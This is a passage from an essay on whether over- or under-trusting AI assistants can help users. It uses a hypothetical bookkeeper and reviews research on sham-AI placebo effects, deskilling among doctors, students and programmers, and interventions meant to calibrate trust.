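This is an exception to the argument for calibrated trust, because her belief directly affects her performance. But she would do better still if she could feel confident without letting it affect which jobs she takes. With complete confidence, she would succeed at 60% of jobs. If she then took a job only when her other work was worth less than £60, she would gain an average of £18 per job offered. Compte and Postlewaite agree that in their main model the flattering memory helps her, while the overconfident belief it leads to has no value of its own. They doubt that people can fully separate the two, because someone who corrects for her optimism may start remembering her failures and lose her confidence. They also suggest a variation in which performance depends on the belief itself, which would make the false belief directly useful.

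If trusting the AI makes her careless, the same mathematics shows that she can gain by under-trusting it. Suppose she can't help relaxing when she feels safe, so her chance of success is 60% minus a fifth of the chance she believes she has. An accurate belief is again 50% and gains her £12.50 per job offered, but believing 43% would gain her about £12.86. To tell which error would help, she would therefore need to know whether trust makes her better or worse at the work.

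Compte and Postlewaite's result also applies only to the long run. While someone is still learning how good she is, a bias may help or harm her. A flattering view lasts only if nothing contradicts it too plainly. They think such a view is easier to keep when success is ambiguous, as when a lecture gets a quiet reception, than when feedback is constant and precise. A bookkeeper who sees each day how many entries the AI miscategorized would struggle to stay overconfident about it.

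The evidence cited for the effect of confidence comes from experiments in which anxiety or low mood impaired people's performance on tests of skills such as mathematics or verbal fluency. It concerns how people feel about themselves, which may differ from how they feel about a tool. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* examined one implication of the theory by comparing US college debaters' predictions with their results. If overconfidence is useful, experienced debaters should remain about as overconfident on average as beginners, even as their individual predictions become more accurate. That pattern would fit the theory, but debaters could also stay overconfident because it does them little harm or because they enjoy it.

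### Experiments with sham AI

Placebo experiments come closer to testing whether believing in an AI improves people's work. In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, that may still help patients who expect it to. Researchers have adapted this by telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. Because no AI is helping, any improvement must come from the false belief or from something else about the set-up.

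Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people scrambled words to solve. In the first experiment, they analysed data from 255 people in three groups, who all got the same 20 puzzles. They told the control group that the difficulty would not adapt, the second group that it would depend on their errors, and the third that an AI would adjust it after reading their stress from a webcam. The groups solved 70.6%, 71.1% and 67.6% of the puzzles, with no significant difference between the control group and the groups told that the difficulty would adapt.

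The second experiment compared the same people with and without the supposed webcam AI. The 75 participants in the analysis expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with it and 21 without. They solved about 24 either way (61.2% with it and 60.8% without), but afterwards they still rated their performance with the AI more highly.

People who expected more help from the AI tended to improve more with it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues see this as partial support for the idea that belief affects performance. But the experiment didn't assign people high or low expectations, so something else may explain the link. For example, half the participants worked on 40 puzzles without the AI before using it, and those who felt themselves improving may have correctly expected to do better next time. The experiment did randomize the order of the conditions, and the higher expectations that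 came with the AI didn't improve scores on average.

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) found a small difference in actual performance. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then chose which of two letters it had been. They did 200 trials with a supposed AI, said to adjust the pace to their stress as measured by sensors on their fingers, and 200 trials in which they were told it was off. In this part of the analysis, which excluded six of the 64 participants, people took 604 milliseconds on average with the AI and 611 without it. They were right 90.07% of the time with it and 89.35% without, or about one and a half more right answers in 200. Practice made a bigger difference to speed, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

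It is doubtful that belief in the AI caused even this difference. Kloft and colleagues had told about half the participants that the AI improved performance and the rest that it made performance worse, but the description had no clear effect on speed or accuracy. This may be because both groups expected to do better with the AI. However, when asked afterwards, only 27 of the 64 said they had fully believed in the AI, and the difference in performance didn't vary with belief. The analysis also allowed for some people being faster than others overall, but not for the supposed AI affecting people differently, which tends to make an average effect look more certain than it is.

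The newest of these experiments found no improvement. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, asked 28 students to click on targets of different sizes and distances with an ordinary computer mouse. They told participants that in one condition an AI would predict and smooth the cursor's movements, and that in another it would also use signals from a sensor under their other hand. Neither AI existed. Participants expected to do better in both conditions than with the plain mouse, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of workload and usability didn't differ significantly. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so the study can't rule out an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues reported.

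Even if that small effect is real, it would rarely make over-trust useful. In their study, people estimated that they got about 13 more answers right in 200 with the AI, roughly nine times the actual difference. If the bookkeeper's chance of success rose by only a ninth of any increase in her belief, and an accurate belief was again 50%, the best belief for her would be about 57%, which would gain her about 20 pence more per job offered than an accurate one. A belief above about 64% would leave her worse off than an accurate one. These figures are only a rough guide, because they apply a result from a letter-recognition task to a very different kind of work.

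False beliefs about an AI can also change what people choose to do. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) found that people took more risks when they expected a sham technology to enhance their thinking. HIIT's summary of the study, *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, warns that this could be a problem as people adopt technologies whose limits they don't understand. In Compte and Postlewaite's terms, overconfidence may have led these people to take risks they should have avoided, without improving their performance.

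The case for a false belief is stronger when someone mainly wants to enjoy what she is doing. Kosch and colleagues cite experiments in which players found a game more immersive after being falsely told that it adapted to them. If the players wanted immersion, the false belief gave it to them directly, and the truth might have spoiled it. The bookkeeper may find her work more pleasant if she thinks a capable AI is helping her, but her clients still need the right figures.

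## Relying less in order to keep one's own skill

A bookkeeper who sorts expenses by hand keeps up a skill that she may need when her AI assistant is down, when a client forbids her to upload confidential records, or when the assistant makes an error that only a skilled person would notice. If trusting the assistant too little leads her to do more by hand, it might eventually serve her better than accurate trust would.

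Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about industrial process control. Designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable at it, but they still expect an operator to take over when the automation fails. By then the operator may have lost the skill through lack of practice, and the situations the automation can't handle tend to be the hard ones. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or giving them practice on a simulator, neither of which requires them to distrust the automation.

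### Ten tasks by hand

Suppose the bookkeeper has 100 tasks and an AI that is right 90% of the time. She is right 70% of the time if she stays in practice and 50% if she doesn't. To stay in practice, she must do ten tasks by hand while the AI is available.

| Tasks for which the AI is unavailable | Expected successes with practice | Expected successes with full reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 90 |
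| 5 | 87 | 88 |
| 10 | 86 | 86 |
| 20 | 84 | 82 |

In the last row, a bookkeeper who practises gets 7 of her 10 practice tasks right, the AI gets 63 of the next 70 right, and she gets 14 of the last 20. If she relies on the AI whenever she can, it gets 72 of 80 right, but she gets only 10 of the last 20.

Practice loses her two successes, because she does ten tasks with 70% accuracy that the AI would have done with 90%. It gains her 0.2 successes on each task she later has to do alone, so it breaks even at ten such tasks. In general, if she practises on h tasks, the AI's reliability is a, and her own is s with practice and u without, the break-even number is

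h(a − s) / (s − u).

This counts every success equally. If a mistake made while the AI is down did ten times as much harm as any other, practice would be worthwhile as soon as she had more than one task to do alone.

Practice can also raise her total when the AI is always available, because it helps her spot the AI's errors. Suppose she checks each of its answers and notices half of the wrong ones if she is in practice, but only a fifth if she isn't. If she relies on the AI for all 100 tasks, it gets 90 right and she corrects two of its ten errors, for a total of 92. If she does ten tasks by hand to stay in practice, she gets seven of them right, the AI gets 81 of the other 90 right, and she corrects an average of 4.5 of its nine errors, for a total of 92.5.

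### Doctors who used AI

These calculations depend on the assumption that people lose skill when they use AI and keep it if they do some of the work themselves. The best-known evidence of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors then worked with or without it depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

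Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. That difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment, but it suggests that the patients or the pace of work may have changed as well as the doctors' skill.

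Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI. This seems more likely than a loss of skill, since the doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. In reply to a different objection, the researchers say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time.

The result also raises doubts about the argument that doing some work by hand protects a person's skill. If AI caused the fall, it did so even though the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, a far larger share than the bookkeeper's ten tasks in 100.

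Two other studies found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it, and measured how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
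|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on them might disappear once they stop using it. But Pedersen and colleagues' own study was too small to rule out a modest loss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

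*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered three years at one centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI didn't decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may naturally get better or worse over that time, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. The medical evidence therefore makes such a loss plausible but doesn't establish it.

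### Students and programmers

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. One group practised with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a tutor version designed to protect learning by giving hints, and a third without AI. The standard chatbot raised grades on practice problems by 48%, and the tutor by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the standard chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

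Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among 52 programmers who had to use an unfamiliar software library. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for complete code. Those with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster at the task. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill people most need to supervise an AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned this by encountering and fixing more errors.

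Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two others had it generate the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference. Still, the last two programmers' scores suggest that a person can learn while an AI writes most of the code. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, cautions that a quiz straight after the task may not predict long-term skill.

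Later experiments partly support these findings. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some of them use an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion. When the researchers instead excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI, the gap shrank to 71% for AI users and 77% for the others.

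Most of the remaining loss was among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. People again chose how to use the AI. Their pay didn't depend on their answers either, so some may have stopped trying rather than become less able.

Results for programming vary with what researchers measure. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used it. Yet *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found almost identical scores on a code comprehension test, 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Both scores were high, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

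These studies mostly lasted minutes or weeks and involved people who were learning something new. The bookkeeper wants to keep a skill she already has, which may take less effort than learning a new one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also stresses that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because experiments are small and records of everyday AI use don't show what people learn.

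### Practice without distrust

Even if these losses are real and lasting, they are a reason to use AI differently but don't show that anyone should underestimate it. The experiments compared people with and without AI, or with different kinds of AI, but didn't compare people who under-trusted an AI with people who trusted it accurately.

The bookkeeper knows that the AI is right 90% of the time, but she does ten tasks by hand because she expects to work alone on 20 others. This practice gives her 84 successes instead of 82. Knowing the AI's true reliability does not spoil this plan, so by the test set out at the start, her results do not show that a false belief is useful.

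Under-trust could easily make her do too much by hand. As in the earlier tax example, if she thinks the AI is less accurate than she is, she will do everything herself. She then gets 70 right, 12 fewer than with full reliance. Doing everything by hand would beat full reliance only if the AI were unavailable for more than half the tasks.

Many people already seem to limit their reliance on AI without holding a false belief about it. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) surveyed software developers and interviewed some. In the survey, 64% named loss of skill as a risk of using AI. Nineteen interviewees, or 95%, said they build up their own understanding before they hand unfamiliar work to an AI. Fifteen did so by asking the AI for explanations, so they trusted it enough to learn from it. People may be less careful in practice than they say in interviews, but learning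 before delegating is consistent with accurate trust.

### When the user lacks foresight or self-control

Under-trust might still help someone who ignores the future. If the bookkeeper thinks only about the current task and her trust is accurate, she uses the AI whenever she can, loses her skill and gets 82 successes in total when the AI is unavailable for 20 tasks.

Suppose that, when she is in practice, her accuracy ranges evenly from 50% on the hardest tasks to 90% on the easiest. If she believes the AI is right 85% of the time, she will do by hand the easiest eighth of the 80 tasks for which it is available, which is ten tasks. She gets 8.75 of these right, the AI gets 63 of the other 70 right, and she gets 14 of the 20 she has to do alone. Her total is 85.75, so her false belief has helped her. If her belief were below 70%, she would do so many tasks by hand that she would be worse off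 than with full reliance.

A user with foresight could choose the same ten tasks for practice while knowing the AI's true accuracy. She could also include some hard ones if practising only on easy tasks left her unprepared. The right amount of practice depends on how often she will have to work alone, and she can't infer that from a low opinion of the AI's accuracy. If the vendor fixed the outages, she could stop practising for them, but an under-trusting user would keep doing the tasks herself.

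People who neglect their skill may also be misjudging their own ability rather than the AI's. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, how much students thought they had learned did not match how well they performed. A regular test without AI would correct that mistake. Telling the students that the chatbot was worse than it was would not show them how little they had learned.

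Others know what they are losing and accept it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026), 54 computer science students built a small game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent did better on the initial task but scored much lower on questions about their own code. They reported understanding it less well, yet still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Their preference may be a lapse of self-control, or a sensible choice if they didn't expect to need the code again. When they later had to extend the game without the agent, they did no worse than the chatbot users, partly because they started with better code.

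Distrust is an unreliable remedy for a lack of self-control, because a person can be tempted by an answer she distrusts if it saves her enough effort. In the survey of developers, 87% used AI to generate code, although only 44.5% mostly or completely trusted its code without changes. Many of them presumably check and edit the code, but their doubts don't stop them from using AI to write it.

A fixed rule would work better than under-trust. The bookkeeper could do the first task of each day by hand, or her firm could switch the assistant off on certain days, as the Polish centres did for their trial. Software can also help by giving hints, as the mathematics tutor did. These measures set the amount of practice directly, and she can keep using them after she learns how good the AI is. Under-trust would fade as she saw the AI give more right answers, and she might then practise less.

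### Skills that are no longer needed

Practice is a waste if the skill will never be useful. If the AI is always available and the bookkeeper's skill doesn't help her spot errors, doing ten of every 100 tasks by hand for practice gives her two fewer successes. She has 20 fewer if under-trust makes her do all 100 by hand.

It is hard to predict which skills are worth keeping. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models one possibility, in which basic knowledge stays valuable because people need it to direct and oversee AI, and advanced expertise still earns a premium. Skills in between bring low returns because AI replaces them directly. The paper assumes this pattern rather than measuring it. If it is right, the bookkeeper should keep enough knowledge of tax rules to recognise a bad deduction, but may not need to stay quick at sorting receipts.

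She should also consider how fast she could regain a skill. Suppose the AI fails for 20 tasks in a row, and her accuracy without practice rises steadily from 50% to 70% over the first ten. She gets about six of those ten right and seven of the next ten. Added to the 72 that the AI got right earlier, that makes 85, one more than if she had practised in advance. Practising in advance helps most when failures are brief and scattered, so that she has no time to relearn, or when mistakes on the first few tasks after a failure do the most harm.

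## Experiments that raise or lower users' trust

The simplest way to test whether miscalibrated trust can help is to give some people a false belief about an AI, give others a true one, and compare their results. The experiments that altered an AI's stated confidence came close, but they didn't measure how reliable people thought the AI was. Other researchers have measured trust while people worked, or tried to influence it with instructions, warnings and explanations.

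### What an adequate test needs

Suppose a researcher recruits bookkeepers to judge expenses with an AI that is right 80% of the time. She tells a random third that it is right 60% of the time, another third 80%, and the rest 99%. Some won't believe her, so she also asks everyone how many of the AI's next 100 answers they expect to be right. She then records how many expenses they judge correctly, how much harm their errors would do, and how long they take, since the over-trusting group may finish sooner. A false belief is useful only if one of the misinformed groups does better than the correctly informed group once she counts both time and errors.

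She can't run this test without knowing how reliable the AI is. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that a direct measure of calibration compares people's trust with independent evidence of the system's performance. The study had no such evidence, so it asked people to judge whether their own trust matched the system's performance. A person who over-trusts an AI would presumably say that their trust matched its performance.

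The researcher also needs a measure of belief that she can compare with the AI's accuracy. If a bookkeeper rates her trust in an AI at six out of seven, nobody can tell whether that is too high for an AI that is right 80% of the time. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and the system's capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so that researchers can relate them to one another.

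Users' confidence in their own judgment matters too, because a bookkeeper who overrates hers may reject an AI's good advice even if she knows exactly how good it is. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) looked for ways to identify users whose confidence in themselves is well calibrated. A full test would measure both that confidence and users' trust in the AI.

The test would also have to be fairly large. In one of the earlier tax examples, believing that an 80% reliable AI was 99% reliable lowered the bookkeeper's score only from 84% to 80.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 3.6-point difference, the researcher would need about 1,760 decisions from each group. If each person made 30 decisions, that would take at least 59 people per group, and more if they differed much in skill.

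Lijo's test met most of these conditions. The over-trusting reviewer did worse, but the users in the test were AI reviewers, not people.

### Whether better-calibrated users do better

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, looked for a link between people's calibration and their performance in an X-ray screening task with an automated aid. Their three measures of calibration explained little of the difference in performance between users.

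We would expect a weak link if many errors of trust are harmless, as over-trust was when the bookkeeper sorted receipts. Differences in skill and discrimination can also easily outweigh differences in calibration. So the result gives some support to the claim that miscalibration is often harmless, but none to the claim that it helps. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because attentive people may both notice an aid's errors and do the work well.

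Giving people accurate information about an aid doesn't necessarily improve their results either. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for mines in images with help from an automated system, and the researchers told one group how many false alarms to expect. This didn't significantly improve their ability to detect mines. They knew roughly how many alarms would be false, but not which ones. When the system gave many false alarms, both groups were worse at telling which images contained mines than when they worked without it. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the aid instead of monitoring the images properly.

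### Trading one error for another

If a bookkeeper simply trusts an AI more, she will accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. Suppose she and the AI disagree about whether 100 expenses are deductible, so for each expense either she or the AI must be right. The table shows how often each of three bookkeepers switches to the AI's answer and how many of the 100 expenses she gets right.

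| Bookkeeper | Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Score if the AI is right in 70 | Score if the AI is right in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 40% | 20% | 52 | 68 |
| Trusting | 80% | 60% | 68 | 52 |
| Discriminating | 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 |

The trusting bookkeeper does better than the sceptical one with the good AI and worse with the poor one. An experiment with only one AI will therefore make the attitude that suits that AI look useful. But a calibrated bookkeeper would know which AI she had. Even if she couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, she could accept every answer from the good AI and none from the poor one, and score 70 with each.

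The difference between the two switching rates is a simple measure of discrimination. It is 20 points for both the sceptical and the trusting bookkeeper and 60 for the third. If a researcher changes people's trust and this difference stays the same, she has probably only exchanged one kind of error for the other.

If a study reports only a fall in over-reliance, readers can't tell whether users became more discerning or started to reject everything. Researchers therefore have to record how often users accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment by Bo and colleagues that measured both over-reliance and appropriate reliance when people got AI advice on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates.

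### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Visser had argued that users need "healthy distrust". In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) later tested whether an instruction to be sceptical would help. They asked 131 people to classify 216 images, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice from a supposed AI. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The researchers ran each task both in a laboratory and online.

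No AI was involved, so the researchers could control how often the advice was right. For the first third of the second session, each piece of advice had a 90% chance of being right. In the next three blocks of 24 images, the chance fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45%. It returned to 90% for the rest of the session.

Everyone learned that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. The researchers told one group to use its advice. They told the other group to use it but remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They added that some errors could be obvious and that intuition was useful for spotting the rest.

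Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory. It shows how well someone tells two categories apart, regardless of whether she leans towards one answer. For the picture task,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of fake pictures she calls fake, F is the share of real pictures she calls fake, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero.

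People averaged 0.95 on their own. Advice raised this by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the sceptical group. For someone who leans towards neither answer, the gap between the groups is about half a percentage point in accuracy. The two groups also gave the same answer as the AI at similar rates, according to the paper's counts.

| Instruction | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Right answers overall |
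|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 85.9% | 46.0% | 79.4% |
| Stay sceptical | 85.1% | 44.2% | 79.2% |

Peters and Scharlau conclude in their abstract that the instruction made performance worse. In the discussion, they more cautiously describe no change, with a small tendency to worsen, which fits the figures better. Only one of the four versions of the experiment showed the expected benefit. When they separated the images by whether the advice was right, they found that the sceptical group gained less from right advice but did not clearly lose less from wrong advice.

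The instruction also didn't noticeably help people tell right advice from wrong. When the advice contradicted their answer from the first session, people in both groups switched to it about 74% of the time if it was right and 34–35% of the time if it was wrong. The gap was 40 percentage points in the sceptical group and 39 in the neutral one.

Making people more sceptical of the AI was unlikely to help in much of this task. People were right about 66% of the time alone, while the advice was right 79.7% of the time overall, so accepting all of it would have given slightly better results than either group achieved. In the blocks where the advice was 90% reliable, people's average d′ of 2.0 corresponds to about 84% accuracy, so most of them would have done better by following the AI more.

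This is good evidence against one brief instruction, but weak evidence about under-trust. The two groups reported similar levels of trust and distrust, so the instruction may not have changed what people believed. Participants rated their trust from one to seven, and no group learned the AI's actual accuracy, so the experiment had no calibrated group for comparison.

People who gave the AI higher trust ratings gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) but also lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). They performed slightly worse overall, though the evidence for that was weak. Their trust may not have caused the lower scores, because people who are poor at a task have good reason to trust an AI more.

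It is less clear how trust responded when the advice got worse. According to the results section, trust fell only after the advice dropped below 75% accuracy and didn't recover when the advice improved, but according to the abstract, trust rose. Performance recovered to about its starting level. If trust did stay low, people were making as much use of the advice as before while saying they trusted it less.

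### Doctors and lay users at high and low trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tracked people's trust from one decision to the next. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning which answer was right, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

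Lay users working alone correctly answered 67% of school science questions with two options. Medical doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients and were right 74% of the time. An AI with calibrated confidence was right on 71% of problems, while an overconfident version, shown only to lay users, was right on 64%.

Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases where the AI disagreed with the user's first answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Lay users showed the same pattern, over-relying on the AI most when they rated their trust at nine or ten and under-relying on it most when they rated their trust below five.

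A very high or very low trust rating isn't necessarily miscalibrated, though Srinivasan and Thomason interpret both as biases that cloud people's judgment. A doctor who is right 95% of the time could be correct that an AI with 71% accuracy has little to offer her, while a less accurate colleague could be correct to rate it highly. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest that future studies compare people's trust with how trustworthy the AI is.

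People's trust also developed as they worked instead of being randomly assigned. Doctors with low trust may have been more skilled, or may just have seen the AI make several errors. In these figures, trust predicts which errors people make, but we can't tell from them how the same doctor would have done with a more accurate belief about the AI.

In later experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason tried to counteract extreme trust. When a user's trust rating was below five, the AI gave a short explanation supporting its answer, and the user had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. Across the lay and medical tasks, this reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13–31% and improved accuracy by 10–19%. When the rating was above eight, the AI instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Showing a supporting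 explanation every time worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy.

The researchers then tried both kinds of explanation with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the science questions. The table covers cases of low or high trust in which the model disagreed with the user's first answer.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
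| Wrong advice accepted, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Across these cases, the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance added up to 83.5% without the explanations and 68.2% with them. Subtracting each total from 100% gives how much more often people switched to right advice than to wrong advice. This difference rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points, so people became better at telling good advice from bad and didn't merely exchange one kind of error for the other.

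This is promising, but each of these two groups had only 30 people, and each group of doctors had only 20. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, but they did not randomize when each person's trust was low or high. An explanation can change how much someone trusts the AI on the next question, so the low-trust cases in the two groups may have come from different kinds of people.

Two of the interventions used only delay. Making high-trust users wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Low-trust users instead saw a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. Srinivasan and Thomason hoped this would correct trust that was too low, but it didn't noticeably reduce under-reliance or improve accuracy. Of these interventions, the message came closest to an attempt to raise trust with a false belief.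 Its failure doesn't show that over-trust is useless, because the message may not have made anyone trust the AI more.

The benefits also have to be weighed against the time they take. Participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each right answer. If an extra 15 seconds raised the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points, they would gain 1.5 cents on average, or $3.60 an hour. A user with an accurate view of the AI might sensibly skip the explanation for so little money. For a doctor with a real patient, the same 15 seconds would usually be worthwhile.

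Outside an experiment, software would also have to detect when a user's trust was too high or too low. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust from how earlier problems had gone, but their best method's predictions had a correlation of only 0.51 with users' trust ratings.

### General and specific warnings

Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that chatbots display, and report mixed results from other studies. Metzger and colleagues found that a disclaimer shown before the conversation didn't change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. Bo, Kumar and colleagues found that a disclaimer that stayed in view throughout reduced over-reliance. Repetition may explain the difference.

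Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which measures that focused on sources made people trust AI less in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false information it gave them.

Results were more promising when people learned where an AI tends to fail. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately across three kinds of task. Such a description may lower a user's trust in some answers, but it does so by making her beliefs about the AI more accurate. The bookkeeper sorted more receipts correctly once she knew that her assistant was worse at handwritten ones. A general warning that made her distrust it on every receipt could instead have led her to sort them all herself and get fewer right.
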